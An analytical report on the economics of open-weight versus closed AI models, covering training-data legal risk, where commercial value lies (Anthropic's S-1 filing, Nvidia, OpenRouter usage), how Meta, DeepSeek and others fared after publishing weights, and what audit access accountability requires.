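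The list of sources made Meta's copying of the books much easier to prove, but it didn't create the legal problem, since Meta would have copied them whether or not it said so. Meta's paper on Llama 2, which came out less than two weeks after the authors sued, said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

A developer that keeps its training data secret can still be sued over it. Anthropic, which publishes neither its weights nor its training data, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books. Publishing only the weights also carries legal risk. Cooper and colleagues used only the weights to show that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter book, and an author's lawyers could hire someone to run the same calculation.

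## Does commercial value lie in the model, the data, the distribution or the services?

A developer can publish its model and still make money if customers pay it for something a rival can't download. People who favour open release usually say customers will pay for data, distribution or services. The figures from late 2026 support this only in part. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, makes enormous profits, but Anthropic earns $17 billion a quarter from closed models, mostly from the newest ones.

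Some of the disagreement comes from the word "value", which can mean at least four things. The first is the benefit to users. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cites an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that people get $97 billion of benefit from AI chatbots beyond what they pay. Value can also mean revenue, which is what customers pay, or profit, which is what remains after costs. The fourth meaning, and the hardest to establish, is an advantage that keeps profits coming after competitors have had time to respond. EMI invented the CAT scanner but had no such advantage. An open-weight model that many hosts sell close to cost can benefit millions of people and earn its developer almost nothing.

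To test whether something gives a leading company a lasting advantage, it helps to imagine a rival that has everything else the company has, and to ask whether lacking that one thing would stop it.

### Revenue and profit, from chips to applications

Someone who pays for an AI application also pays indirectly for a model, the data centre that runs it and the chips inside. Of the companies along this chain, Nvidia has the strongest financial results. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Net income was 56 per cent of revenue, and about 93 per cent of revenue came from data centres.

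Anthropic's accounts became public because it plans to sell shares. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. The table gives the main figures as Nolan (2026) reported them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
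| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Nvidia's profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic's operating loss makes its business look weaker than it is. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin makes the business look stronger than it is, because it leaves out both these charges and share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to what customers pay for, since most of it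 is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue to cover everything else. Computing for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion, or 60 cents of each dollar. Selling access to a good closed model is therefore very profitable, but developing its successors uses up most of the proceeds.

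Much of Anthropic's spending goes to cloud companies, which rent out data centres. By late October it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through their online marketplaces, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. The cloud companies collect a fee on those sales as well as payment for the computing, and they also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. These sums measure the money that will pass through the cloud companies rather than the profit they will keep, since they have to buy the chips and build the data centres first.

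Applications are harder to separate from models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, applications that Anthropic built on its own models. Claude Code customers may be paying for the software, the model or the way the two work together, and the revenue figures don't separate these. Nagle and Yue expect applications to capture a substantial share of the profits eventually, because anyone can build them on a model that somebody else has paid to train, but they don't support this forecast with application companies' accounts.

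### What Anthropic tells investors about its position

American law requires a company selling shares to describe the risks to its business. Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong, so listing a risk does not mean the company expects it to happen. These disclosures are still useful when they describe the terms on which customers buy.

About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. Kahn reported that many of their contracts let them cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. By November its own commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, had reached about $895.4 billion.

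So far customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, Rijo reported, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months. But the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, and any of them could afford to test alternatives thoroughly.

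Anthropic also warns that it may have to cut its prices. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is under 4 per cent of third-quarter revenue, which suggests that competition is pushing prices down but hasn't yet eliminated most of the margin.

Anthropic's own evidence suggests that its main protection against rivals is its next model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI automate its research, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic adds in the November amendment that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as AI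 dramatically accelerating progress.

If models older than six months bring in less than a fifth of revenue, Anthropic could publish each model at that age and risk only a small part of its direct sales, though cheap copies of the older model would attract some customers who now pay for the latest one. Publishing its newest models would put most of its revenue at risk.

### The premium for the best closed models

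A rival with Anthropic's customers, computers and sales staff but only last year's model would probably lose business quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to a period when its models compared less well with others in practice. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This explanation is consistent with a dependence on recent models, but it is one commentator's view, and he also mentions claims that summer depresses usage.

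Customers pay a lot for what looks like a small lead. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored three index points below the highest-scoring closed model and cost 60 per cent as much. The same open-weight model cost 30 per cent as much as Fable 5, so Fable 5 cost about twice as much as the closed model that outscored it. Businesses that choose Fable 5 anyway must be paying for something the index doesn't measure.

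A benchmark index averages many tests, so models with similar totals can differ widely on one of them. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. A law firm searching the documents of a large case would care far more about that difference than about a few points on an index.

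Mistakes can also cost more than the model does. Suppose a programming task costs $10 with the best model and $3 with a cheaper one, and the cheaper one fails on one more task in every ten. If each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix, at $100 an hour, the extra failures cost an average of $10 per task, which is more than the $7 saved. The best model is then worth its higher price, even though the cheaper one does just as well on nine tasks out of ten. The higher price would not be worth paying to sort customer emails, where a mistake might cost a few cents.

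For large companies the bill is also small compared with their other costs. About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reported that those customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. The price may matter more to smaller businesses. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-recycling company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published in June. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the following quarter, so new spending more than offset any switching.

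A lead in model quality doesn't last. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months, or about threefold a year. A company would struggle to charge high prices without a better model than its competitors, but it must replace that model every few months to keep the advantage.

### How readily customers switch

If customers cared only about ability and price, many should already have moved to open-weight models. Nagle and Yue tried to measure how many hadn't. They combined benchmark scores with 2025 usage and price data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection.

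Closed models processed on average 80 per cent of the tokens and cost about six times as much per token as open ones, so they received about 96 per cent of the money spent (0.8 × 6 = 4.8, against 0.2 for open models). Closed models led by about 10 per cent on the main benchmarks, and open models caught up with each new closed model within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then looked for customers using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. They simulated moving all of this usage to the better open model. Customers on OpenRouter would have saved between $104 million and $146 million over the year, which is 57 to 80 per cent of everything they spent there. Their preferred estimate of the savings across the whole market is $24.8 billion. Moving users of open models to closed ones produced gains of at most $1.23 billion.

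The $24.8 billion is much less certain than the pattern behind it. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market, and the calculation relies on a market-size estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. With other estimates, the saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. More fundamentally, the simulation treats benchmark scores as a full measure of quality. Open-weight models seem to do better on public tests than on secret ones, so some of the customers who appeared to be overpaying may have noticed that the cheaper model was worse at their work. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't see everything customers care about. They suggest the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons for paying more, but can't separate these with their data.

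Other research on the same marketplace suggests that customers do respond to price and quality. Fradkin used OpenRouter data to study how customers substitute one leading closed model for another, and has since widened the work with Demirer and colleagues. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Demirer and colleagues as finding that the number of open-weight models, and of companies making them, has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023. It also notes that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace rises and falls with their relative price and capability. Some customers therefore switch when the difference is large enough, but the response was weak for a long time. The essay *Tokens Aren't Fungible* put open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at a stable 30 per cent despite their much lower prices.

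On 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the company whose models received the most requests on OpenRouter, ending Google's 51-week lead. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there that month were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. Two weeks after taking the lead, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. This was the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded.

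These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They exclude businesses that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud marketplace, people with a chatbot subscription, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. The last group uses only open models, while the others mostly pay for closed ones, so the omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. People who use a routing service can also switch models easily, so they will behave differently from a customer such as a bank with a two-year contract.

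Open models can lead in tokens while closed models lead in revenue. If closed models' share of tokens fell to 30 per cent but they still cost six times as much per token as open ones, they would account for 72 per cent of the revenue. This explains how open models could overtake closed ones in tokens on OpenRouter in the same quarter that Anthropic added more than $5 billion to its revenue.

### Data

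Given Nagle and Yue's puzzle, commercial value may still lie in the data, the distribution or the services. "Data" covers three things, and the argument for open release is stronger for some than for others.

Text scraped from the web or bought is the least likely to stop a rival, because the rival can scrape the same sites and approach the same publishers. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) argues that leading companies will entrench themselves through their control of complementary assets, including access to huge amounts of non-public data. An exclusive licence for a large archive might give a company that kind of control. But several Chinese developers have come within months of the best closed models, so any exclusive archives that American companies hold haven't kept these developers far behind.

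Feedback from users seems a better candidate. People who use a model show its developer what they want and where it fails. The developer can train on that information to improve the model, which attracts more users. Azoulay and colleagues call this a data network effect. The effect does not seem decisive. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, but Anthropic, with a far smaller audience, passed OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Axios reported. Those figures cover only spending by Ramp's clients, but they suggest that the kind of feedback matters more than the quantity. For example, a developer may learn more about programming from a few thousand programmers correcting an agent's code than from millions of people asking for recipes.

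Publishing a model weakens this advantage as well, because customers who move to other hosts take their requests and complaints with them.

Expert-made training tasks, such as a faulty program with tests that pass only once it is repaired, are harder to replace. A rival without them would fall behind on the professional work businesses pay most for, though it could commission its own or distil a finished model. Anthropic says in the filing that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, which would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this revenue came from distillation. If they are right, rivals were willing to pay Anthropic's full prices for examples to train on. That would show that expert-quality data is very valuable, but also that keeping it secret offers limited protection,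 because every answer the model produces reveals some of it.

### Distribution

A company has an advantage in distribution if it can reach customers more cheaply than its competitors can. It might make its assistant the default on a phone, bundle it with office software that businesses already buy, or add it to a customer's existing contract. It can do any of these without having the best model. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Google's search engine and Amazon's shop relied on technology that competitors understood well, and that the companies kept their customers through good products, constant improvement and network effects. They also cite synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through their brands and distribution more than two decades after patents on the formulation expired.

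Anthropic is a counterexample in AI. It had no operating system, search engine or office suite, yet its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026. It could sell through other companies' distribution, since a business with an Amazon or Google cloud account can buy Claude through the marketplace it already uses. Anthropic depends for nearly half its sales on these competitors, which charge for this and could in principle favour their own models.

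Distribution probably matters more where people don't compare products closely. A programmer who spends all day with a coding agent will notice if another is better, and may try several in a week. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email will mostly use whichever one has a button in the email program. The company that owns the email program could publish its model and lose few of these users, because hardly any would look for another host. Distribution can therefore protect a company's revenue after it publishes a model, but mainly if the company already had a large business before it built one.

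### Hosting, security and support

The argument for services is that a business needs much more than a model's weights. Somebody has to run the model reliably, keep it up to date, connect it to the company's systems and provide support when it fails. The 12-point gap Mozilla found between how often open and closed models reach production supports this, especially as more developers used open models (79 per cent) than closed ones (71 per cent), with half using both.

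When developers were asked what made open models difficult, 27 per cent named the cost of computing, 26 per cent security and compliance, and 24 per cent maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Companies that develop closed models usually include what customers' security departments ask for: an independent report on the provider's security controls (SOC 2), support for American rules on health data, and a promise not to keep what customers send. A company that downloads an open model's weights has to arrange all of this itself or find a host that has.

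Certification may be less important than the list suggests. Mozilla found that developers who had given up on open models complained about cost and compliance roughly as often as those who still used them, but complained more about operating the models. The 12-point gap may also have a simpler explanation. Open models are free to try, so developers probably start more experiments with them that they never intend to finish.

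A rival without these services would lose many customers, but it could add the services by hiring a support team, paying for a security audit and letting a cloud company do the hosting. Every other host can do the same, which is a problem for a developer that publishes its model and hopes to live from services. Large cloud companies already have the certificates, the support staff and the customers' trust. Services bring in steady revenue, but they give a model's developer no particular advantage over a company that only runs the model.

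### Computing power

In 2026, computing power is a better candidate for where commercial value lies than data, distribution or services, though it is usually left off the list. A rival with an excellent model and no chips couldn't serve its customers or train a successor. Even a rich company can't always solve a shortage quickly by spending more. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, yet it spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing that it says "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts.

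Data centres are fairly generic in Teece's sense, but they can still be very profitable while they are scarce. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through its Grok models, has agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for payments that could reach $3.1 billion a month, more than half of what Anthropic earned each month in the third quarter. SpaceX's computing power hasn't been enough to win over Anthropic's customers, but it has given SpaceX a large share of what those customers pay. Either company can cancel the agreement at 90 days' notice.

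A developer that owns its computers can also publish a model while keeping control of the machines it needs to train the next one. Azoulay and colleagues make this point about Meta, which released Llama's weights and planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices.

Companies that sell chips or computing time benefit most from the open release of models. Nvidia earns money whichever model its chips run, and a free model leaves customers with more to spend on hardware. That gives Jensen Huang a commercial reason to support open weights, whatever the merits of his argument about safety. A developer that rents computers from others doesn't benefit in this way, because computing is mainly a cost for it.

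This advantage may shrink when supply catches up with demand. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the expensive short-term capacity. It has also agreed to lease about $161 billion of systems that use Google's chips, Parekh reports, so Nvidia's customers have at least one alternative at very large scale. But the leases run for five years and new data centres take a long time to build, whereas an open-weight model can catch up with a closed one in a few months.

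### The "no moat" memo as a forecast

An internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" leaked in May 2023. A moat, in business slang, is a lasting advantage. The memo warned that open models had been "quietly eating our lunch" while Google and OpenAI competed with each other. It predicted that well-funded companies with secret models would lose to nimbler developers working in the open, largely because improving an existing open model was rapidly becoming cheaper.

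The technical half of the forecast has held up well. Open-weight models catch up with each closed model, usually within months, and a given level of ability soon becomes cheap. By August 2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on the best-known routing service. The memo was also right that customers would be free to leave, as the risk factors in Anthropic's filing confirm.

The commercial half of the memo's argument has held up badly. More than three years later, the available evidence suggests that closed models still bring in most of the money, and one developer's quarterly revenue from them is about twelve times what it was a year earlier. The memo assumed that a lead of a few months would be worth little, but businesses have paid heavily for it, at least while each new model could do valuable work that the previous one couldn't.

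The memo was also largely wrong about who would catch up. It predicted that small groups would do so by adapting models cheaply, but Kimi K3 came from a company able to train on an enormous scale. Cheap fine-tuning has produced a huge number of variants, but the models that compete with the best closed ones come from developers that pay for their own expensive training runs and need some way to recover the cost.

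Azoulay and colleagues made nearly the opposite forecast in 2024. They expected established technology companies to use their control of computing power and other assets to dominate the market for general models, leaving start-ups to build applications on top. They argued from economic theory and the history of other industries, without data on AI sales. The rise of Anthropic and Moonshot contradicts their forecast for start-ups. But Anthropic reached its position by paying established companies for computing power and selling through their marketplaces, which is much closer to what they predicted than to a market without moats. If progress slowed and each new model was only slightly better than the last, customers would have less reason to pay for the newest one, and the memo's commercial prediction might still come true.

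## How have companies that published their models fared?

If publishing a strong model does a developer little harm, the finances of companies that have done so should show it, but these companies earn money in very different ways. Meta and Nvidia would be rich without any AI model, DeepSeek and Moonshot sell little besides AI models, and OpenAI and Google publish models weaker than the ones they charge for.

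### What the signers of the open-weights letter sell

Few signers of the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* depend on selling access to their own models. Of the 25 signers of the original version, perhaps four are mainly model developers: Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Reflection. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, while Microsoft and IBM sell software and cloud services. Box, Replit and ServiceNow build products that use models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same.

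Microsoft later published a longer list, which adds Amazon, AMD, Intel and the data-centre company CoreWeave. It also includes Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which sell access to models that other companies have published. Hosts of this kind undercut the developer in the cost-recovery example.

Most of these companies gain when a good model becomes cheap, because they either buy models themselves or sell products to customers who need a model first. The signers advise organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. This is sensible for customers, but a company like Anthropic would sell less if everyone followed it. The signers' commercial interest doesn't make their argument about safety wrong, but it does make their enthusiasm poor evidence that publishing costs developers little, since few signers would bear that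 cost.

OpenAI and Google do sell access to closed models, so their signatures look more significant. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions, widen start-ups' access to computing power and invest in shared data and testing tools. OpenAI can support all of that without publishing its best models.

### Meta's changes of policy

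In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg gave several commercial reasons for publishing Llama besides Meta not selling access to models. He expected rivals to match any one model soon, so publishing it would give away little. Meta would also benefit if outsiders improved Llama and built tools for it. It had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, which suppliers then adopted as standards. Zuckerberg also didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones.

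The claim that releasing Llama would not hurt Meta's revenue was almost certainly right at the time. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising, and making Llama free to download gave advertisers no reason to leave Instagram.

Meta then moved closer to the companies that sell access to their models. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg had grown more cautious about open release. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, which worried developers who had built their projects on Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that before this release, critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. It also describes how Meta reorganised its AI laboratories, bought 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of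 dollars.

In July Meta began charging businesses for access to a model for the first time, according to Quartz (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, cost $4.25 per million output tokens, and Zuckerberg said Meta's prices were roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Selling access was a tiny part of Meta's business compared with advertising.

A month later Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that can run on a laptop. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to challenge DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. But Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) pointed out that Meta was promising to release only some of its models.

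Meta's licence terms have since become stricter as its models have become stronger. Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially, including by selling access to it. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others can't. Meta is withholding the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

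A company would behave like this if publishing a model lost it money, and publishing a better one lost it more. Concern about safety could produce much the same pattern, since a stronger model is also more dangerous to release, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. But safety doesn't explain the commercial terms as well, because a criminal will ignore a licence that a large company with lawyers would probably follow.

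### Licences that keep some of the revenue

Meta's Llama licences restricted only the largest companies, which left smaller hosts free to compete. Mistral set stricter terms for Mistral Large 2 in 2024, letting anyone download the model for research but requiring businesses to buy a licence to use it commercially.

Under terms like Mistral's, researchers can still examine the weights, and the developer keeps much of the revenue it would lose to free hosting. But the developer gives up some benefits of openness, because start-ups are less likely to build tools for a model they have to pay to use.

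Muse Spark Open may be an attempt at a middle way. Meta named seven companies, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, that offered the model on the day of its release, so the licence evidently permits some commercial hosting. If those hosts pay Meta a share of their sales, Meta earns money from a published model. If they pay nothing, the licence's restrictions may serve mainly to keep the largest competitors from using it.

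### Companies that sell chips, shopping or cloud services

Nvidia has even less reason than Meta to worry about lost model sales. It publishes the Nemotron models, but almost all its revenue comes from data centres. Its quarterly profit is more than $65 billion, so losing several hundred million dollars in sales of access to Nemotron would barely change it. Nvidia can therefore afford to publish models, but its profit doesn't show whether publishing them makes financial sense.

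Amazon has a cloud business and an online shop. Customers pay Amazon for computing when they run its open-weight model, Ergo, or Meta's Muse Spark Open on its cloud. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, also has a cloud business and a large online shop. Apple benefits from Meta's release too, because Meta recommends running Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

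Amazon has invested in Anthropic and collects a fee when customers buy Claude through its marketplace. If Amazon published a model as good as Claude, it could hurt both the investment and the fees. Ergo is about six months behind the best closed models, so it is much less of a threat. A company that sells something else can therefore still have a reason not to publish the strongest model it could build.

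### DeepSeek and other companies that live by their models

DeepSeek is a harder test of the claim that publishing models does a company little harm, because it has no advertising or cloud business to support it. It took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Anthropic was earning about $70 million every nine hours in the third quarter.

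On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging more at busy times. The table gives the figures from *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

| Price per million output tokens | Before | Off-peak from 16 August | Peak from 16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

In September DeepSeek's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. An annual rate projects a short period's sales over a full year, so this one is equivalent to about $83 million a month, eight times the average from January to July. Prices rose less than fivefold, so usage must have grown too. The News International's *Chinese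 AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026) adds that the higher prices didn't drive customers away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors the revenue figure while raising money from them, so audited accounts would be a useful check.

DeepSeek's weights are public, yet it more than doubled its prices and apparently kept its customers. This seems at first to contradict the cost-recovery example, in which other hosts force the developer to cut its price almost to the cost of running the model.

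The most likely explanation is that the old prices were very low. If other hosts could barely cover their costs at 87 cents, they had little room to undercut DeepSeek, and it could raise its price somewhat before they became a threat. DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and one would expect a company short of computing power to introduce peak pricing. Other hosts also need scarce chips. Even at peak times, V4-Pro costs about a twelfth of the $50 that Anthropic charges for Fable 5. The increase therefore shows that a publisher can charge more than it used to, but not that it can charge close to what a closed leader does.

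### Who pays for DeepSeek's research

DeepSeek spends over 70 per cent of its computing power on training new models, The News International reports, and Liang told investors that making money comes second to research. Anthropic similarly spent about 80 per cent of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research and future models. But Anthropic's customers pay for much of its research, while DeepSeek relies mostly on investors.

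DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which closed in June, and was reported in October to have raised another 100 billion, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，"技术理想主义者"梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. The October round was worth about $15 billion, nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). At September's rate of revenue, DeepSeek would need 15 years to take in that much from customers.

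Some of the investors may care about more than DeepSeek's profits. Liang personally invested about 20 billion yuan in the first round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence and had repeatedly told investors so. The Chinese government's AI investment fund took part in the first round, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the second.

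Others sell things that become more valuable when good models are cheap. Tencent runs a cloud business and some of China's most popular apps, and 孔 says the investors cover chips, electricity, computing power and applications. DeepSeek has few complementary assets, but its shareholders have many, so they could profit from a free model even if DeepSeek never makes much money from it. This puts them in a position rather like Meta's in 2024.

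Moonshot has also raised money easily. 孔 reports that it is valued at about $50 billion and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, and MiniMax have already listed there and begun the process of listing in mainland China. These companies have all published strong models, so publishing them doesn't prevent a developer from attracting investors. But a high valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, and they may expect it to publish less in future.

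In the United States, some developers of open-weight models have had trouble raising money because investors doubt that a company can earn enough from a model it gives away. Hedlin proposes two ways to help fund open models, on the assumption that revenue from customers won't be enough. The federal government would commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and closed developers would sell those developers the right to distil closed models.

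### OpenAI's and Google's weaker models

OpenAI and Google have published models that most of their paying customers wouldn't choose, which limits what they give up. OpenAI released gpt-oss just before the stronger GPT-5, and Google publishes the Gemma models but keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. A free model may attract developers who later pay for a better one, but it may also take some sales from the company's cheapest services. Neither company's overall growth shows which effect is larger, because the paid models were improving at the same time.

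OpenAI's Dean Ball objected to the open release of Kimi K3, a rival's model. His objection is compatible with OpenAI's support for the July letter, because OpenAI loses little by publishing a model well behind the frontier but could lose a lot if a rival releases a free model close to the frontier.

### Telling the effect of openness from the effect of being behind

DeepSeek's revenue is under 2 per cent of Anthropic's, even at September's higher rate, but DeepSeek might have earned just as little with closed models. Its models are weaker than Anthropic's, many American and European businesses are reluctant to use a Chinese service, and American export controls make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips.

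The comparison is also misleading because companies choose whether to publish. Developers whose models are behind have less to lose by publishing, so they are more likely to do it. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Companies that publish would therefore tend to earn less than those that don't, even if publishing had no effect on revenue.

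No company seems to have published the strongest general-purpose model of the day while depending on sales of it. OpenAI published GPT-2, a leading language model, in 2019, but the company wasn't yet selling access to any model. Moonshot has come closest with Kimi K3, which on release ranked first in developers' blind votes on website code and beat its closed rivals on several other tests. But it trailed Fable 5 on real software-engineering problems, 81.2 to 86.6, and on professional work.

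In 2022 Stability AI helped publish Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was then competitive with the best closed ones, and tried to build a business on its models. By the spring of 2024 the company was short of money and its chief executive had resigned. Stability AI had also spent heavily on computing and had well-funded competitors, so its failure is only weak evidence that publishing models is ruinous.

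Better evidence could come from models that developers sell for a while before publishing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If a developer's sales of such a model fell by 40 per cent in the two months after it published the weights, while sales of a closed model of similar quality and age fell by 10 per cent, the difference of 30 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the share of sales lost by publishing. A single comparison could easily mislead, because a developer may choose to publish a model when it expects sales to fall. An average over a dozen releases would be more convincing, especially if their dates were fixed well in advance.

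DeepSeek's price increase offers a different test, because anyone can compare DeepSeek's price and share of traffic for V4-Pro with those of other hosts running the same weights. If DeepSeek kept most of the traffic while charging clearly more, something besides the model must be keeping customers there, such as its reputation or a more reliable service. If customers moved to cheaper hosts as soon as those hosts had enough chips, the cost-recovery example would be about right.

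Audited figures for DeepSeek may be available soon. 孔 reports that the company plans to submit its listing documents by the end of 2026. Those documents should show what it earns from selling access to its models, what it spends on training, and perhaps how seriously it takes competition from other companies that host them. They won't show what the leading developer would lose by publishing its models, because no company has yet put revenue like Anthropic's at risk by doing so.

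## What would audit access need to cover for accountability to work?

If a leading developer published its weights, the benefit to outsiders would depend on whether they wanted to know about the model or about what people at the company knew and did.

### Which evidence answers which question

The table sets out the access an auditor needs for nine common questions.

| Audit question | Access the auditor needs | Do published weights provide it? |
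|---|---|---|
| Is the model biased against some groups? | Many queries; for a tool already in use, its past decisions too | Yes for the model, no for past decisions |
| Does the model deceive people? | Its answers, some of its activations, and examples already known to be lies | Yes, apart from the examples |
| What is the worst the model can do? | A version without refusals, or the ability to fine-tune one, with outside filters switched off | Yes |
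| What did the model learn from? | The training data, or a way to search it | No |
| Do the safeguards work in use? | The live product, its filters and their error rates, and usage logs | No |
| Do customers get the model the auditor tested? | A copy of the tested model, plus the live service or deployment records | Only where a host offers the plain model |
| Did the company know about a risk before release? | Internal test results, messages and interviews | No |
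| Does the company follow its own safety policy? | Records of release decisions and exceptions, and interviews with staff | No |
| What caused an incident? | The exact model version and settings, logs, messages and interviews | At most the model version |

An auditor can seldom replace one kind of evidence with another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design, the settings and the random seed. These models may differ in accuracy or fairness, so an auditor who has only the data can find reasons to suspect a problem but can't establish how the finished model behaves.

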